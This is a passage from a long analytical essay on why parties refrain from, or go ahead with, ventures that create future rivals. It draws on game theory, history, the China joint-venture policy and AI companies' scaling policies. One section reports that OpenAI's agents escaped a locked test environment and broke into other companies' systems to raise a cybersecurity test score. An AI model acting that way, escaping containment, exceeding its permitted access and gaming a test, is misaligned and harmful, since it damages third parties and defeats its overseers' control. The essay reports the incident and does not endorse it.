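The difference for all offers together could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Players also seemed to learn, since the overall rejection rates were almost the same the first time through, at 55% and 54%. Tingley notes that other researchers, working independently with a different model, also found more conflict when the future mattered more.

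The theory predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. It predicted that players with little future ahead of them would accept nearly all the generous offers, and that players with more future ahead would reject every offer. In fact, the first group rejected about a third, and the second accepted more than a third. Something besides the calculation, perhaps a sense of fairness or confusion, affected many of their choices.

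A patient founder may refuse to create a rival, but once one exists, patience gives the founder more reason to act against it while it is still weak. Leaders who strengthen a rival because they have short horizons may also refrain from attacking it for the same reason. A rival that knows its founder is patient therefore has more reason to expect an attack.

Tingley's players could not refuse to create the rival, because the change in power was coming whatever they did, and they had gained nothing from causing it. Unlike Edelstein's leaders, they also knew exactly when it would come and how large it would be. Because the game lasted minutes, it tested whether people could reason about a future they might not reach, but not whether they would care about one fifty years away.

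The fights were also wasteful. Suppose the chance of another round is 70% and the players agree that the declining player will keep 70 cents of every prize for as long as the game lasts. He can expect about $2.33 and the rising player $1.00, while a fight in the first round would bring them about $2.13 and 80 cents. Both would prefer the agreement, but the rising player cannot credibly commit to it, because from the second round on he could demand 76 cents instead of 30.

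## Whether the future rival can be bound or paid

Tingley's players fought because they could not easily promise restraint, and the same difficulty can stop a venture before it begins. If the rival that a venture creates could commit to sharing its gains with the founder, nobody would need to forgo a venture that produced more than it destroyed.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose a ruler collects 10 from a poor country. Letting industry develop would raise this to 20 but also enrich a new group of merchants and factory owners, who would then have a 60% chance of taking power. A ruler who loses power gets nothing, so development is worth 0.4 × 20, or 8, to the ruler, which is less than the current 10. The ruler therefore blocks it, even though it would double the country's output.

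The new group could offer to pay the deposed ruler 4 out of the 20. This would raise the ruler's expected payoff by 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, to 10.4, and the ruler would allow development. The new group would gain too, since it would have a 60% chance of keeping 16 and now has no chance of getting anything. But after a takeover the ruler would have no army and no court to appeal to, and the new group would do better to keep all 20. The ruler foresees this and blocks development. In the first section, the same commitment problem kept the rich country from trading.

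Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem. The new group isn't rich yet, because its wealth would come from the development that the ruler is blocking. If it borrowed the money, the ruler could keep the payment and block development anyway.

### Sudden and gradual shifts of power

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes the same problem between states. War is costly, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting, but a rising state may be unable to commit to it. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect an attack, and neither side misjudges the other. In 1914, for example, Austrian and German leaders feared that a more powerful Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Fearon argues that a Russian promise to hold back would have been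 so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

A bargain can survive some shifts in power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. He finds that the same condition underlies models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars.

Suppose two states share 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of this, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning this year and a 70% chance from next year on, as in Tingley's experiment. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 56 a year from fighting, and so will leave the declining state no more than 44. The declining state therefore fights, even if the rising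 state offers it the whole 100 for the first year.

Peace would be possible if the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 50%, because it could then expect 40 a year from fighting and could leave the declining state as much as 60. When both states are very patient, peace in this example becomes impossible if the chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

A large shift can also be harmless if it is slow. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30% to 70% over ten years, by four points a year. It can give up the whole 100 in each of those years, because waiting is better for it than fighting while it is still weak. For the declining state, at a discount rate of 3%, ten years of 100 followed by 44 a year forever is worth as much as a steady 58 a year, more than the 56 it would get by fighting at once. A more patient declining state needs a slower shift. At a discount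 rate of 1%, the same offer is worth only about 49 a year, and the shift would have to take about 25 years.

Sometimes the concession itself makes the other side stronger. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that two states can avoid war by transferring land a little at a time, as long as each transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. This may not work for a mountain pass or a river, because whoever holds it gains a sudden advantage. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of what the states are dividing, only a fairly large jump in the odds can cause war. When that share is a fifth, the jump must again be at least 25 points.

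In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more.

Colonies and trading partners usually grow over decades. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts of power "exceedingly rare". A founder may therefore have a good chance of avoiding war with a rival that trade has created, but can still lose a great deal without a war. In the example, the declining state could have kept as much as 76 a year if the balance of power had not changed, but it ends with at most 44. A founder who foresees this may refuse the venture even if war is unlikely.

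The founder could instead maintain an army to deter the rival, which would not require a promise from the rival. Powell points out that this can become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose the two states in the example together spent 25 a year on arms, while a war would destroy 20 a year and leave the winner with nobody to arm against. They would together lose more by keeping the peace than by fighting, so at least one of them would prefer war, provided both were patient.

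### Rulers who fear replacement

The ruler who blocks development fears that it would make the ruler easier to remove. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) calls this the political replacement effect and distinguishes it from the fear of losing income. A group that loses income but keeps its power can tax the people who have gained. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of land, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the aristocracy's hold on power.

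In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which can be a legal reform or anything else that raises output. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler and decide whether to do it. Adopting the technology makes citizens richer and therefore more content. But it also makes the ruler easier to replace, because change may enrich challengers or cause unrest in regions where the ruler has not stationed troops. A new ruler always adopts the technology, so citizens can get it by removing a ruler who blocks it.

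The ruler compares the chance of staying in power with and without the technology, and gives more weight to the chance with it because there is more to tax. The table applies their formula to a technology that raises output by 10%, assuming that the average cost of replacing a ruler is three times as high if the ruler blocks the technology. A value of 100 is what a ruler certain to stay in power would get without the technology.

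| Average cost of replacing a ruler who adopts, as a share of output | Chance of staying if the ruler adopts | Chance of staying if the ruler blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | adopt |
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 66 | 70 | block |
| 30% | 80% | 100% | 88 | 100 | block |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | adopt |

The ruler in the first row faces strong competition and adopts the technology because citizens would probably remove a ruler who didn't. The ruler in the last row is secure either way and adopts it for the extra revenue. The two in the middle block it because they have an advantage over their challengers that they could lose. But under the same assumptions, every ruler would adopt a technology that raised output by more than about 30%.

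The ruler's discount rate doesn't affect these choices, because the extra revenue and the danger of removal arrive at the same time. The model therefore shows how a near-term rival can deter a ruler, but not that a rival in the distant future would.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider rulers with income from the old order, such as rents from land that serfs work. Rulers with more of this income are more likely to block change because they have more to lose. A better-educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it makes industry more profitable, though a ruler may neglect education for fear that educated people would organise. In this version, blocking may eventually end. Rulers lose power from time to time, each new ruler adopts some new technology, and the gains from technology eventually outweigh the old rents. The formula implies that patient rulers stop blocking sooner, since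 income from industry grows and the old rents do not.

A foreign threat can also lead a ruler to allow development. In the first example, blocking development was worth 10 to the ruler and allowing it was worth 8. If a foreign power has a 30% chance of conquering the country if it stays poor, and no chance if it develops, blocking is worth only 7. The ruler then allows development, even though it may create a domestic rival.

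### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialised much later than others. In Russia, Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825 amid an attempted coup by the Decembrists. Russia built only one railway line during his thirty-year reign. Historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite say the government deliberately held back economic development. It feared that factories would concentrate revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let them move around, and that education would create opposition to the monarchy.

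Officials in the Habsburg Empire had similar fears after the French Revolution. They opposed large enterprises because they thought industrial workers would spread revolutionary ideas. Emperor Francis I refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The first line came only after he died in 1835, and the government kept much the same policies until the revolution of 1848.

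Both governments changed policy after a shock. Defeat in the Crimean War convinced Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, that Russia's backwardness left it open to attack. He freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. The Habsburg government freed its peasants after 1848 and began to promote industry.

Britain's landowners did little to bring about the industrial revolution, but they didn't resist it. They conceded the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. German landowners came to support industry later. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobles, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism, and the Prussian state was suspicious of railways. From the 1850s the Junkers formed an alliance with industrialists. Prussia's conservative elite could later block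 national laws through the upper house, where Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes, and the Junkers obtained protection for their farm products.

These arrangements partly replaced the payment that nobody could enforce in the first example. The old elite let the new one grow rich but kept enough power to defend a share for itself. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the German elite's security, and in part the British elite's, came from coalitions those elites had formed. They take a ruler's security as given in their model, and they say the model needs a theory of how such coalitions arise.

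Japan's Tokugawa shogunate, a coalition of large landowners, virtually prohibited overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's leaders began to industrialise in self-defence. They gave much of the new industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government, which reduced the danger of creating rivals at home.

The table gives the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrialisation per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

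| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 |

Russia and Austria-Hungary fell far behind, but so did Italy and Spain, whose rulers Acemoglu and Robinson don't examine. Fear of revolution may have slowed industry in the first two countries without being the main reason they were poor.

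These cases are still the best evidence that the prospect of creating a rival can deter a beneficial venture, because historians report the rulers' own reasons. Francis, for example, turned down a particular railway because he feared a specific consequence. Edelstein had to infer leaders' concerns mostly from their actions.

The evidence that the replacement effect explains which rulers blocked new technology is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say that conclusive evidence would need statistical tests. They have no independent measure of how secure each ruler was. The tsar appointed every minister personally and faced no parliament, so one could easily class him as one of the highly secure rulers who, under the model, should adopt new technology. Arslanov (2016) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson interpret historical cases with a systematic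 bias, though he is criticising their broader claim that inclusive institutions cause growth.

The rulers also thought the threat was close. Francis had seen revolution destroy the French monarchy, and Nicholas had faced a revolt at the start of his reign. Each feared for his own throne, whereas a minister who strengthens a foreign power can usually expect a successor to face the consequences. Revolution broke out in the Habsburg Empire only 13 years after Francis's death, even though he had blocked development. Russia had its revolution in 1905, about fifty years after it began to industrialise in earnest. The cases show that fear of an imminent rival can delay development for decades, but they are weak evidence about rulers who expect trouble in a century.

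### Employees who may become competitors

A company that employs researchers also risks that they will leave and use what they have learned to start a rival firm. Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan modelled this problem in 1983 and found that a suitable contract can set the researchers' pay to account for the possibility that they leave.

Suppose a project will earn a company 200 if the researcher stays. If the researcher leaves to compete, the company will earn 90 and the new firm 60. The researcher could earn 100 elsewhere over the same period. Once the project is finished, the company can offer a bonus of 60 to keep the researcher, much less than the 110 it would lose to competition. The researcher expects this bonus, so will accept a starting wage of 40. The company pays 100 in total, the same as if the researcher could never leave, so it has no reason to cancel the project.

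Sometimes both do better if the researcher leaves. If the new firm would serve different customers, the company might still earn 150, and together they would make 210 instead of 200. The researcher would again, in effect, pay the company in advance for the chance to earn 60 later, by accepting a starting wage of 40. The company would keep 110, compared with 100 if the researcher stayed.

The company pays the bonus because the researcher would otherwise leave, and the researcher stays because the bonus is worth as much as the new firm. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on a promise that the stronger party will later want to break. The ruler can't make a similar arrangement because the new group in the country can take everything, while a researcher who leaves can take customers but not the whole company.

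The contract may not work if the researcher can't live on a low starting wage or doesn't believe that the bonus will ever come. If the two sides can't agree in advance on how to share the later gains, the company faces what economists call a hold-up problem, in which an investor holds back because someone else may decide how to divide the return. Powell mentions the same problem as one reason that political leaders fail to make worthwhile investments.

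Companies can also use a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining or starting a competitor for a set time. In the example, an enforceable clause would remove the need for a bonus, but the researcher would then want the full 100 at the start. The company would earn the same either way. The clause could even prevent the new firm that would have benefited both sides, unless the company agreed to waive it for a price.

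California courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete clauses, yet technology companies there employ large numbers of researchers. The prospect of creating competitors doesn't stop these companies from hiring, though it might affect whom they hire and what they let new researchers learn.

### Guarantees given before the power arrives

A state that expects to become overwhelmingly powerful may want to reassure others before they try to stop it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could offer if other governments came to believe that AI would give it lasting dominance. They are unsure whether AI could do this, but the belief alone might tempt a rival to attack first, so they look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

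They describe two obstacles. A penalty that seems severe today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, either because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

These obstacles weaken the usual ways of making a promise believable. An aggressive government would have even more reason than a peaceful one to spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, since it would gain more from avoiding an early war. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the government at least as much as domination would benefit it. If domination is worth 1,000 and the damage to a country's reputation is worth 100, an aggressive government will promise restraint and later break its word. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries might no longer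 be able to.

A deposit would make the promise more credible. The United States could place assets with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep in another country and use remotely. The host country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a dominant country might take it back by force.

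The United States could also try to make an attack impossible by building weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or AI systems that refuse to help subjugate another country. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Other governments would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, and that each AI system would build the same limits into its successor. The last requirement resembles the problem that leads Gans's paperclip AI to leave its specialist switched off.

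Another proposal would punish a violation automatically, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals today.

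An imperfect guarantee can still work if the other side is uncertain. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can bring dominance, an 80% chance that the United States would achieve it if it is possible, and a 60% chance that a dominant United States would destroy the foreign country's independence. The combined chance is about 38%. If the government rates the harm of losing independence at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30, it attacks, because the expected harm of waiting is about 38. If American guarantees reduced the 60% to 40%, the combined chance would fall to about 26% and the government would wait. Patell and Guest add that a guarantee may need to last only until others catch up.

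The United States already exists and can negotiate over such guarantees. A founder may have nobody to negotiate with, because the people who will run a colony in a hundred years have not been born. The founder can write limits into the colony's charter, but later colonists will decide whether to obey them.

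## Whether one party decides or many

A founder who can't bind a future rival can still refuse to create it. But if someone else creates it, the founder faces the same danger without the gain.

### A game with several founders

Suppose several parties can each create the same rival. Each party that does so gains 10, but every party, including the creator, loses 45 if the rival exists. Creating a second one adds no harm, because one rival is enough to ruin everyone. Each party's result depends on its own choice and on whether any other party creates the rival.

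| Choice | Nobody else creates the rival | Somebody else does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refrain | 0 | −45 |
| Go ahead | −35 | −35 |

If everybody else refrains, a party does best to refrain too, because it gets 0 instead of −35. If anybody else goes ahead, a party does best to go ahead too, because it gets −35 instead of −45. "Everybody refrains" and "everybody goes ahead" are therefore both stable, since no party can do better by changing only its own choice. This is a stag hunt, the game that Salib thinks AIs may face when they consider building successors.

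A party usually has to guess what the others will do. It should refrain if the chance that nobody else goes ahead is more than 10/45, or about 22%, so a party that is 75% sure somebody else will create the rival should still refrain.

Small doubts about many parties can add up to more than that. Suppose each other party has an independent 10% chance of going ahead. With 14 others, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^14, or 22.9%. The average loss from refraining is then 34.7, slightly less than the 35 lost by going ahead. With 15 others, the chance falls to 20.6% and the average loss from refraining rises to 35.7, so the party goes ahead.

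The table gives the largest number of other parties with which refraining is still the better choice.

| Chance that each other party goes ahead | If the rival costs everyone 45 | If the rival costs everyone 450 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 149 | 378 |
| 5% | 29 | 74 |
| 10% | 14 | 36 |
| 20% | 6 | 17 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse only doubles or triples the largest number of other parties at which a party still refrains. Delaying the harm lowers that number. At a discount rate of 7%, a party that thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of going ahead refrains with up to seven others if the harm of 45 comes ten years after the gain, but with only one other if it comes twenty years after.

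Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. If each party in a group of 15 thinks each of the other 14 has a 10% chance of going ahead, they all refrain. In a group of 16, the same suspicion leads them all to go ahead.

These figures assume that the parties decide independently. If 16 parties have the same information and reason alike, there may be a 10% chance that all go ahead and a 90% chance that none does. Refraining is then clearly better. Armstrong and Sandberg's doubts about universal restraint in space apply to differing civilisations and to differing groups within them.

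The result changes if each creation adds harm. If every further rival harms everyone by another 45, a party that goes ahead always gains 10 and loses 45, so each party refrains whatever the others do. This holds whenever the added harm is above 10. Below 10, both outcomes are stable again. With an added harm of 5, refraining is better with up to 19 others instead of 14, but if 15 parties all go ahead, each ends with −105.

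Added harm doesn't always produce restraint. Suppose every creation, including the first, reduces everyone's payoff by 5. Each party then makes a net gain of 5 by going ahead, whatever the others do, but if three or more go ahead, they all lose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the climate game with an uncertain threshold, so the parties need an enforceable agreement.

### When most people refrain and it doesn't help

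Experiments show that a few people can easily undo the restraint of the rest. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, called generations. The first generation had a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next one, but if it took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

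A player who helped to empty the pool lost nothing by it, unlike the creator of a rival. Even so, 68% of the players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 pools due to continue to a second generation, only four survived the first. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players exhausted the pool.

The arithmetic resembles that of the constructed game. If each of five players has an independent 68% chance of taking a fair share, all five do so only about 15% of the time. The pools did slightly better, perhaps because a player who took very little could make up for one who took too much.

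In another version, each player proposed an amount and everybody received the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived every generation. A greedy minority could no longer exhaust a pool, because three moderate players out of five were enough to save it. At the original rate of 68% moderate players, a group would have at least three of them about 81% of the time. Players also became more moderate under the median rule. 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance of a moderate majority to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people are willing to leave something for the future but don't want to be the only ones who do.

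Voting affected a pool's survival much more than the likelihood of another generation did. Lowering the chance of another generation by ten percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by only 4.6 points, while lowering the amount a group could safely take by ten units reduced it by 14.6 points. Under all these conditions, groups that voted did far better than groups whose members chose for themselves.

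But most pools survived only when the vote bound everyone. In a third version, three players followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 generations. About 84% of pools survived when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

A partial agreement might work better against a created rival. Suppose 13 of the 16 parties in the constructed game bind themselves to refrain, and each of the other three has a 10% chance of going ahead. The chance that none does is about 73%, so the 13 have no reason to regret their promise. Those three also have good reason to refrain, because the rival would ruin them too, whereas the two free players in the experiment had no such reason.

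Not every electorate would vote for restraint. A selfish player in this game would vote to take the maximum, so the votes saved the pools only because most players were willing to give up money for strangers. Players could earn at most $1 from the game, and a government deciding whether to give up a profitable trade might not find a majority that generous. Even if it did, the vote would not bind any other country.

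### Technology in exchange for a market

For decades, foreign companies that wanted to sell in China had to hand over part of the rights to their technology to Chinese companies that might later compete with them, often through joint ventures. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) studied this policy in *Quid Pro Quo*, using a model of the world economy.

The Chinese market was valuable to foreign firms. According to Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, General Motors sold over 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe. He reports the model's estimate that by 2010 Chinese firms had obtained more than half of all the technology they owned from foreign firms. The three economists could not observe these transfers directly, so they worked out how much technology China must have demanded to produce the foreign investment that took place.

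In the car industry, China capped foreign ownership of joint ventures at 50%. The foreign company contributed designs and know-how, and the Chinese company provided factories and workers. The first venture, between American Motors and a Beijing company, began in 1983, and Volkswagen started another in Shanghai a year later. At first the ventures mostly assembled imported kits, and the Chinese partners learned little from this. In 1994 the government banned the kits and required local parts and research centres.

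Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, found that malfunction rates in Chinese carmakers' own models fell by more than 75% between 2001 and 2014. These rates were 65% higher than those of joint-venture models in 2001 and 33% higher in 2014.

To find out how much the partnerships had contributed, Bai and colleagues checked whether each Chinese company became good at the same things as its foreign partner. For example, BMW's venture made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's made cars that used little fuel. Chinese partners tended to share these strengths in the cars they made on their own. But in the published version of the study, the researchers attribute only 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own models to these ownership ties.

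This figure is compatible with the estimate that Chinese firms got over half of their technology from abroad. The figure covers only the car industry and measures only what partners gained beyond other Chinese carmakers, which also learned from the foreign companies around them. The larger estimate covers all technology in the Chinese economy, including what the joint ventures used.

A carmaker that stayed out of China would therefore have denied one company a modest advantage without preventing Chinese competition. In a 2023 draft, Bai and colleagues count 23 joint ventures and seven Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner. One of the seven was BYD, now among the world's largest makers of electric cars. If Volkswagen had refused in 1984, China would still have had American Motors as a partner, and Volkswagen would have lost its place in the market.

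The constructed game would explain the carmakers' choice this way, but neither study tests that explanation. The sales were worth so much that the companies might have accepted even without competitors. Holmes and colleagues did find that the policy made China considerably better off and the countries that invested there worse off. That fits a situation in which each company gains less from its deal than its home country loses.

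Patents suggest that the companies foresaw some of the competition, but how much is unclear. When a Chinese and a foreign company jointly owned a patent in China, the Chinese company's name was almost never on a matching patent abroad. Prescott concludes that foreign companies shared rights to their technology inside China but not outside it. He points out that General Motors would have had little reason to share its designs with its partner SAIC if SAIC could then have sold the same cars in the United States.

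Patents did little to protect much of what the partners were learning. According to the 2023 draft, only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in China's car industry came from a joint venture. Bai and colleagues found that knowledge spread through engineers and other workers who changed jobs, and through suppliers that served both partners. Keeping a partner's name off an American patent did not stop a company's engineers from taking their experience to another Chinese employer.

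Neither study covers what executives had expected. Holmes and his co-authors assume in their model that transferred technology stays in China, so the model leaves out the danger that a partner will use it to compete abroad. It does suggest that the prospect of having to share technology discouraged companies from developing it. By 2010, rich countries' stock of knowledge was about 5% smaller in the model than it would have been without the policy. If companies held back at all, they did so by inventing less, and they continued to invest in China.

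### Why AI companies continue

AI companies face a similar choice, but some of their leaders warn that the venture could end in catastrophe. Anthropic's safety policy covers dangers as severe as "existential threats". A company that builds AI systems despite these dangers may expect its competitors to build them if it stops.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

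The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations.

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

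In between, Anthropic is free to continue. In April it clarified that it also remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it.

These conditions resemble the two stable outcomes of the constructed game. Anthropic commits to restraint if nobody else is about to create the danger or if everyone else is being careful. If every company adopted the same policy, each would have to show restraint once the others were careful, but none would have to go first.

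"Clear evidence" is also a demanding condition. Suppose Anthropic had four competitors, each with a 30% chance of soon building a comparable model. The chance that none would is about 24%, which is hardly clear evidence of a lead. But a party in the constructed game should still refrain when that chance is 22%, which is slightly lower. On those numbers, Anthropic could go ahead under its policy when refraining would be better even for Anthropic.

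But the answer depends on the gain. If going ahead were worth 30 to the company instead of 10, it would refrain only when the chance that nobody else would build the model was above 67%. Four competitors, each with a 10% chance of building it, would then be enough to make the company continue, since the chance that none of them builds it is 66%. "Somebody else will build it" is therefore a much stronger argument for a company that expects large profits. An outsider who sees the company continue can't easily tell how much the profits influenced the decision.

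Anthropic's argument also includes a factor that the game leaves out, which is that a careful company may make the outcome safer by taking part, so that a second creation does some good rather than merely no harm. Suppose its participation lowers everyone's loss by 5 if somebody else has already gone ahead. If each other party has a 10% chance of going ahead, the company should join in once there are 12 others, instead of 15. But nearly any company could claim to be more careful than its competitors, and if they all joined in for that reason, they would create the race that each was trying to make safer.

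In a post explaining the change, Anthropic gives other reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The US government had begun to emphasise competitiveness over safety. Some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. These problems could have led Anthropic to loosen its promise even without competitors.

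Anthropic's staff nevertheless cited competition prominently when they defended the decision. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The original promise was less binding than it seemed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member who had pushed for the change pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

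### A request for a binding vote

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help the companies stop together, by supporting an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at its release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

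The letter asks for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, and signing it did not oblige anyone to slow down now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement in which OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". The signatories resemble the players in the experiment who were willing to hold back if a vote bound everyone else.

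It is harder to tell whether the companies think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since they would have reason to sign in either case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma, which is the less hopeful of the two. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors would need power to punish cheating. If they are in a stag hunt, it might be enough for each to see that the others have stopped.

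### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI did stop some of its work on its own in 2026. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

OpenAI paused in response to an incident that had already happened. If it had stopped training before its agents broke into anything, because of what they might do, it would have been acting on a forecast. Even then, the pause would have concerned a system that OpenAI had already built, whereas the argument from anticipated rivalry is about founders who refrain before the rival exists.

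The difference between additional harm and harm that one creation has already done may explain why OpenAI could pause alone. When its agents break into another company, they do new damage that OpenAI has to answer for, so stopping them is worthwhile however careless its competitors are. If several companies are close to building a machine that could ruin everyone, one company's pause may only change who builds it first.

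An incident can still change what a company later expects. After his company's agents broke into somebody else's computers, Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. Many similar warnings, including some from his own field, had been available to him before the breach.

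## Britain and Canada in 1763, the United States and China in 2000

In 1759, British forces took Quebec and Guadeloupe, a sugar island in the Caribbean, from France. The next year, pamphleteers argued over which conquest Britain should keep when peace came. One warned that keeping Canada might lead Britain to lose the American colonies it already had, but British readers could also find assurances that this would never happen. Britain kept Canada, and thirteen of those colonies declared independence in 1776.

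### Sugar or Canada

The exchange began with John Douglas's *A letter addressed to two great men on the prospect of peace*, an open letter to William Pitt and the Duke of Newcastle, who led the government. Douglas urged them to keep Canada and Nova Scotia so that the American colonies would be left in peace. He stressed "the infinite consequence of North America" and wanted France shut out of Canada completely.

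An anonymous reply, *Remarks on the letter address'd to two great men*, soon followed. Scholars generally credit it to William Burke, with some help from Edmund Burke, the future statesman. Its first argument was financial. William Burke estimated that Guadeloupe's sugar would bring British merchants a net £300,000 a year, while French Canada's entire fur trade, even at its best, had been worth less than £140,000. Britain had once supplied much of Europe with sugar, but by 1739 its exports had dropped to about 4,000 large casks a year, while France exported 80,000.

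Burke then compared how closely the two kinds of colony were tied to Britain. Caribbean planters sent their children to school in England, spent their fortunes there and sat in the House of Commons. Food was so expensive on the islands that nobody could run a factory. The northern mainland colonies produced corn and cattle, as England did, so they had little to sell there. They had their own colleges and were starting to make their own goods.

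With the French gone, Burke expected the mainland colonists to spread inland almost without limit and become a numerous, hardy people who had little to do with England. Britain might then lose what it already possessed, "perhaps in no very distant Period". He thought there were worse neighbours than one who kept the colonists in some awe, and he would have declined Canada even if Britain could have it for nothing. The colonies already existed, but by his reasoning keeping Canada would turn them into a rival.

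Under Burke's plan, Britain would protect the colonies by keeping the Ohio country and the fort at Niagara, which controlled the route between two of the Great Lakes. France would get back a smaller Canada that could do less harm.

Readers had some grounds to distrust William Burke, though. He said that the danger of independence was a matter for ministers and unfit for public discussion, so he gave few reasons for expecting it. He also held a government post in Guadeloupe, which he would lose if the island went back to France.

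### Franklin's promise of loyalty

Benjamin Franklin also had an interest in the question. He was in London to represent the Pennsylvania assembly, and he wanted Britain to keep Canada. In his reply, *The Interest of Great Britain considered, with Regard to her Colonies*, Franklin argued that the French in Canada could make Britain spend two or three million pounds a year in America whenever the countries were at war. If war came one year in four, ending that expense would save Britain about £600,000 a year on average, twice the sugar profit Burke had claimed for Guadeloupe.

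Franklin thought forts would not solve the problem, because French-backed raiding parties of five to fifty men could slip between them. He compared colonists who relied on forts to people in Hackney relying on the Tower of London to protect them from burglars.

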